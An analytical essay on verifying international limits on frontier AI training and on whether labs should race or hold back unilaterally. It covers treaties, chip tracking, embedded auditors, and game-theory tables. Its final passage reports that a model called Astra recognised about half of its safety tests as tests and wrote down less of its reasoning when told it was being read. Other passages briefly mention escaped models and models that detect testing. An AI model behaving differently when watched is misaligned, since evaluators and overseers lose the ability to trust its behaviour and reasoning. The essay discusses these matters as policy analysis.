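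Negotiators have to choose between a strict limit on training compute and one they can verify. MIRI's proposed treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and two rival proposals set theirs at 10²⁷. A hidden facility that looked like a supermarket could exceed the lower limit in a month. Exceeding the higher limit within a year would take nearly 100,000 chips, but it would also allow training runs that use about 250 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1's.

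The estimate that satellites can detect facilities with as few as about 10,000 chips comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a country could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that roughly a million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of ownership records.

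Algorithmic research is harder to detect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so people running a secret project would eventually want a large cluster. Scher recommends that inspectors review the training code on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done banned research elsewhere.

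Internal use of a model may be the hardest activity to observe from outside, because a lab that broke a 90-day waiting period would need no new building or extra chips. Thresholds based on research speed are also hard to check from outside, because the best evidence is inside the company. Anthropic redacted much of that evidence from METR's public report, and an American or Chinese lab seems very unlikely to share such evidence willingly with the other country's inspectors.

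### Article IX and its auditors

Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, sets out how countries would verify the ban on research. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, told them what the treaty restricted, and imposed penalties severe enough to deter them from breaking it. The agency would also give researchers a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident.

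An international agency would check that countries were enforcing the ban. Its staff could interview people who had worked on restricted topics and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. It could also embed auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs or projects that closely resemble banned research. Its findings would go to the treaty's executive council, with as many personal and national secrets removed as possible.

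The auditors would resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, but would look for banned research rather than check safety commitments. The US nuclear regulator has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors who could read a lab's logs could also check compliance with a waiting period or a threshold, so it could be useful for governments to introduce them before agreeing on which limit to impose.

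Monitoring people's whereabouts is much harder to justify, since most of those monitored would have broken no law. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. The number of people monitored would at least be manageable, probably in the thousands or tens of thousands.

This approach becomes less effective as AI takes over the research. A secret project might then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, leaving few employees to interview and few potential whistleblowers. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Inspectors could monitor AI systems doing research more closely than human researchers, and with fewer legal objections, but only on chips they knew about.

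### Hardware that could show how chips are used

Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected hidden training with a probe on one chip's power supply, without access to the operator's software. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and taught a detector to flag anything different. The detector caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among a model's ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

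The detector's reliability depends on those first recordings. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. The test also used a single chip and a very small model. More fundamentally, the detector distinguishes training a model from running one. An AI system that does research by planning experiments and writing code is a running model, so the detector would not reveal that it had violated a waiting period.

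*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would record short digital fingerprints, called hashes, of the data passing through it. Inspectors could later choose some of the fingerprints and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

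Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, which is a major advantage between rivals. But the device is still only a design, and it would reveal little about a system that trained its successor inside the same data centre, because that work would not need to cross the monitored cables.

A meter built into a chip could count the chip's operations directly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. On-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so if work began now, they would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. Until then, limits such as the computation threshold in the EU AI Act rely on figures that companies report themselves.

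Tools for locating chips have advanced further. Nvidia will require some foreign cloud providers to use a location tool that already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The proposed Chip Security Act would require tracking by law. The US chip industry's association called the act's requirements potentially infeasible, but a congressman said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

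Even perfect tracking of chips would not show who was using them or for what. Some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains.

### How much certainty a pause needs

In June 2026, Anthropic described demanding conditions for a credible pause. Well-resourced labs at or near the frontier in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that secretly continued could take the lead.

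Scher and colleagues sound much more confident. They believe their treaty would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if countries implemented it today. However, they concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

The two positions are compatible because they set different standards for verification. The treaty's verification is meant to keep any secret project too small and slow to reach superintelligence, while Anthropic wants each lab to know that its rivals have stopped. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would fail Anthropic's test but might be too small to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty also names an adjudicator and specifies what would end the halt, both of which Anthropic asks for.

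The treaty's claim is also weaker now than when it was first made. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that small data centres and the research ban would be hard to verify, and warned that verification would become much harder if AIs did most of the research. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D.

### The comparison with arms control

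Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left it.

That precedent supports tracking new chips, since inspectors could watch a few chip factories in much the same way. It helps less with monitoring how people use chips. The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding one was enough to prove a violation. Finding a chip would not be enough, because the same chip can forecast the weather or train a frontier model. Governments also owned the missiles, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems.

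The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. An AI agreement could be worthwhile even if it lasted only a few years, provided researchers used the time well. But Anthropic points out that earlier verification systems took decades to build, and it does not think the world has that long.

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer match, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. It lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever done so, which suggests that political risks may deter countries from using even a strong inspection power.

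Scher sees one reason AI agreements could be easier to keep than nuclear ones. A nuclear weapon gives a country power, but a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat than one that saw superintelligence as a source of power, so agreement about the danger could matter as much as better inspection technology.

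### Who would punish a violation

Within a country, a regulator or prosecutor would act against companies and their staff. Existing penalties are weak. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from breaking its own published threshold. The penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill include prison for people and dissolution for companies. Enforcing a waiting period would probably require penalties between these, such as a large fine and a longer wait for the next model.

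Criminal penalties could have a large effect even if the police caught few offenders, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. But if AI could do most of the work, the few people who continued might still achieve a great deal.

Punishing a country is much harder. Scher's options start with stricter inspections, like those in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, then move to sanctions, visa bans and frozen assets. As a last resort, countries could destroy AI infrastructure, as the United States and Israel damaged Iranian nuclear facilities with a cyberattack and later with airstrikes. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and nobody could bomb data centres in the United States or China without risking nuclear war.

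Each of those two countries could more credibly threaten to resume its own development if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a threat would work. In its example, total computing power doubles every six months during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. A country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six months if it cheated after two years.

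Both sides must therefore spend more on monitoring to discover cheating in time. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving its cost would extend the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. These figures depend on invented national payoffs, so they are not forecasts, but they show why a long pause would also need limits on new chips to slow the growth in computing power. A waiting period suffers less from this problem because a lab that ignored a 90-day wait would gain at most 90 days on each generation.

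### As less computation suffices

Better algorithms make every limit on computation harder to enforce. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Training the same model would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. Training that today needs one of the world's larger data centres could then be done in a building that is hard to tell from a supermarket in satellite images.

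Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the tracking of new ones does. Governments could keep lowering the legal limit, but they would then have to monitor many more facilities, and more groups would be able to break the rules. MIRI's ban on research into better algorithms would slow this process. The most durable version of prohibition therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

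Thresholds and waiting periods would also be less effective if they applied only to a few large companies, because a small developer might eventually be able to run the same self-improvement loop without an embedded evaluator or any legal duty to wait.

### Diplomacy and the conditional treaty

Twenty-two political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

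World leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI models has no legal force and defines no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China was among its first signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also does not include a slowdown. Testing before deployment would miss developers' internal use of their models.

The United States and China have taken smaller steps together. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a meeting on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

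An incident channel could help a government show that it had not ordered an escaped model's attack on the other country's systems. But neither step limits training or self-improvement. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A treaty that did not require an immediate halt might be easier to negotiate. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a conditional treaty. Developers that train models using more than a set amount of computation would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models,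 and both the United States and China would need to join.

Like a company's threshold, this treaty would let countries that disagree about the danger accept the same rule in advance. It would also take the final decision away from the companies. But it puts the burden of proof on the institutes, whereas MIRI's treaty would keep development halted until researchers had solved the main alignment problems. The institutes would have to judge models that can recognise when they are being tested, and a government might press its own institute not to pause a national champion. The institutes would also need to define "unacceptable". US nuclear regulators aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a reactor's core being damaged in any year, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

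The conditional treaty would also need most of the same verification as a ban. Countries would have to register their chips and admit inspectors well before the institutes ordered a pause, or nobody could check whether development had stopped.

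## Whether restraint by some makes everyone safer

Until governments can agree on a limit and check that companies follow it, each company has to decide whether to hold back while its rivals carry on. The competitive argument against holding back is that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one takes the lead, so the careful developer does more good by staying in front and setting the standard. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up, according to The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*. InfoCom reports that the company said it could stop alone tomorrow, but that this would do little except change who was leading.

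Amodei calls his version the "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, then relies on competition for staff and customers to spread them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

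Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that setting an example still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. thezvi argues from this that such a company has less reason to race for first place. thezvi also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices mainly because they want the job.

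In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that only companies that are ahead can delay a risky project or spend more on monitoring. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also assumes that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post.

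### How far ahead the leaders are

Amodei estimates that the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An outside estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, near the lower end of that range. The leading US companies are closer to one another. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis' index. These comparisons cannot include models that companies keep entirely to themselves.

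A US company that slows down should therefore worry first about other US companies. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a lead of six or seven months over China, but half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival. A federal law could remove the domestic part of the problem by slowing all US companies at once.

China would remain a competitor, but its progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese labs can train on US models' outputs, copy methods that US labs have shown to work, and benefit from leaks and theft. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It expects that limits on US companies' computing power or automated research would use up a sizeable part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. Longer delays before public release would probably preserve or even widen the lead, because Chinese labs would have less to copy, though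 they would not slow AI self-improvement inside US companies.

These estimates weaken the claim that the United States can't slow down without an agreement with China. They are less reassuring about a long slowdown during rapid self-improvement, because a pause loses more ground after AI research is fully automated than before. 80,000 Hours points out that a month's pause today sets a developer back about a month, but a rival whose AI can do all of its research might make several months of progress in that time.

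The value of leading is also disputed. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because political systems shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

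### The case for stopping alone

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander named the opposing view SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in his essay *Against SURA*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others do not.

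Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. Buterin (2026) describes its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Careful companies widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Alexander fears that SURA would wreck Plan C by taking the most careful people out of the leading labs.

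Zvi accepts this dependence on Plan C and considers it Alexander's strongest point. But Zvi expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, and entirely rejects the excuse that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts in practice to racing, because every group believes it is the responsible one and would conclude that the plan allows it to race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his further worry that labs following Plan C would start to see one another's progress as a threat, which would make it harder for them to agree on the pause the plan needs.

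Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree, but in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says this is no reason for the better side to surrender. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because a country can control its own nuclear weapons, while a misaligned superintelligence would threaten its builder too. Pace offers a different comparison, in which a drug cartel plans to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens plans to do it first, arrest the cartel and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them as well. This is a good argument for a law that stops everyone, but it depends on a government that can stop both groups, and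 a company deciding alone cannot stop its rivals.

Häggström's moral argument for restraint is that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than just slow down. On this principle, a company has no reason to wait for guarantees from rivals. But the principle assumes that stopping might delay the disaster. Those who cite competition as a reason to continue deny this, or believe that stopping would make the disaster more likely.

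Stopping can be temporary, however. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company halt its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others do not follow. Such a company would keep its safety researchers and risk only part of its lead. Employees can also raise awareness without quitting. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development (reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, though it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

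### The premise that decides the argument

Alexander and his critics largely agree that a global pause would be better than a race. They disagree most sharply about whether a careful company could turn a lead of several months into a safe superintelligence. Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C has a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months.

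Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful one would make it safe 90% of the time and the careless one 50% of the time. If both stay in the race, the chance of a safe outcome is 70%. If the careful company quits, the chance falls to 50%, unless its departure makes the careless one safer, perhaps by frightening governments into regulating. Quitting is the better choice only if it raises the careless company's chance of making superintelligence safe by more than 20 percentage points.

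If alignment were so hard that the careful company would succeed only 55% of the time, its presence would raise the overall chance of success from 50% to just 52.5%. Quitting would then be worthwhile if it made the careless company safer by more than 2.5 percentage points, which a modest public alarm might achieve.

Apart from Alexander's 90%, these figures are invented. The evidence from 2026 makes 90% look optimistic. Auditors have no established way to clear a model, and Anthropic, one of the more careful companies, took about seven months to find a break-in recorded in its own transcripts. No one knows how much one company's departure would change what the others do.

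### Two developers choosing

The best choice also depends on what the rival does. Suppose two equally careful companies can each race or hold back. Leading is worth 20 points, and if neither gets ahead, each expects 10. Each company loses 100 points in a catastrophe, which has a 5% chance of happening if both hold back, 20% if one races and 25% if both race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
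| **A holds back** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −20, B: 0 |
| **A races** | A: 0, B: −20 | A: −15, B: −15 |

Each company does best by doing what the other does. If both hold back, each gets 10 − 5% × 100 = 5. If A races alone, it gets 20 − 20% × 100 = 0. But if B is already racing, A loses 15 by joining in and 20 by holding back.

In general, holding back is the better choice when

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > half the value of leading

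Changing the chance of catastrophe or the value of leading gives different results:

| Change to the example | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold back | Race |
| Chances of catastrophe one-fifth as high | Race | Race |
| Chances of catastrophe three times as high | Hold back | Hold back |
| Leading worth 40 | Race | Race |
| Leading worth 8 | Hold back | Hold back |

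With the lower chances of catastrophe, both companies race and get 5 each, although they would get 9 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. To hold back, companies in that position need an outside rule or a credible threat of retaliation, whereas in the original example each needs only to be confident that the other will hold back.

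Visibility matters most in the original example. If A cannot see what B is doing, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If B can see A holding back, B does best to hold back too, so Irving's conditional pause could work. With the lower chances of catastrophe, B would take advantage of A's pause, and only A's threat to resume could restrain B. Irving warns that companies are bad at carrying out such conditional plans, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

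The argument from competition changes the table more fundamentally. If A's restraint let a careless B lead, and that raised the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 30%, A should race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Warning A that a catastrophe would be worse than it thinks would then strengthen its case for racing.

The table also includes only the companies' gains and losses. A catastrophe would harm billions of other people, who gain much less from one company's lead, so the public should want restraint in many cases where a company would choose to race.

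### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

When Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, accused it of warning that RSI could end humanity and then racing ahead. "You want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said Anthropic did not want a pause and was using "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of its share sale. The accusation became more credible in November, when ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

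Anthropic answers that it has already made sacrifices. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei cited the company's four-month withholding of Mythos and its refusal to serve firms under Chinese control. Withholding Mythos is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow the self-improvement loop, because the company kept using the model internally. Anthropic has since delayed a pretraining run and the full internal use of a frontier model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. These delays are better evidence because Anthropic lost research time by making them.

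A company can race and still sincerely want everyone to slow down. Whether it supports rules that would bind it is a fairer test of its sincerity than whether it races. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises the company's leaked draft bill because any order to halt training would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Amodei's November principles would give regulators far more power. thezvi suggests asking Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei's stated objections to a pause include the loss of AI's benefits, an objection that would apply even if every rival stopped.

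WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced his latest steps. One day's trading proves little, and the company had disclosed the delay earlier, but the rise does not support the idea that investors make any restraint impossible.

### What rivals have done since September

Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators has had the clearest effect. OpenAI made a similar promise, and the White House Accord recommended related measures to six companies. This fits Amodei's theory, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face.

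The response to Anthropic's delays has been weaker. Hours after Amodei's essay on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible basis for pacing. Neither step delays a model. OpenAI did pause in August and September, but it did so because of problems with its systems, and the first pause came before Amodei called for pacing.

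Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November. It is too early to say that the delays have influenced no one, since Amodei announced the waiting period only days ago and rivals may respond in 2027. So far, though, companies have been quicker to copy a practice that barely slows them down than one that delays them by weeks. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure wide compliance.

### Competitive pressure on the other strategies

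Thresholds come under the same pressure as a ban, but later. A threshold barely restricts a company until the company reaches it, so many companies can promise to respect one. The promise then requires a company to halt when its models are most valuable and its rivals may be close behind. OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's policies already take less careful competitors into account, which suggests that the companies expect this problem.

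Control measures usually require a company to give up less, and it might adopt them whatever its rivals do. If monitoring takes away 1 point in the example above and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, it is worth having even in a race. The pressure to skip safeguards grows when they require a long delay, more human review or a less capable model.

Companies can also weaken control measures quietly. A rival could eventually notice that a competitor had broken a ban by training a much larger model, but it could not easily see that the competitor had reviewed less code or ignored doubtful test results. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. Astra recognised about half of the safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone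 was reading it. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, but this did not resolve the testers' doubts.
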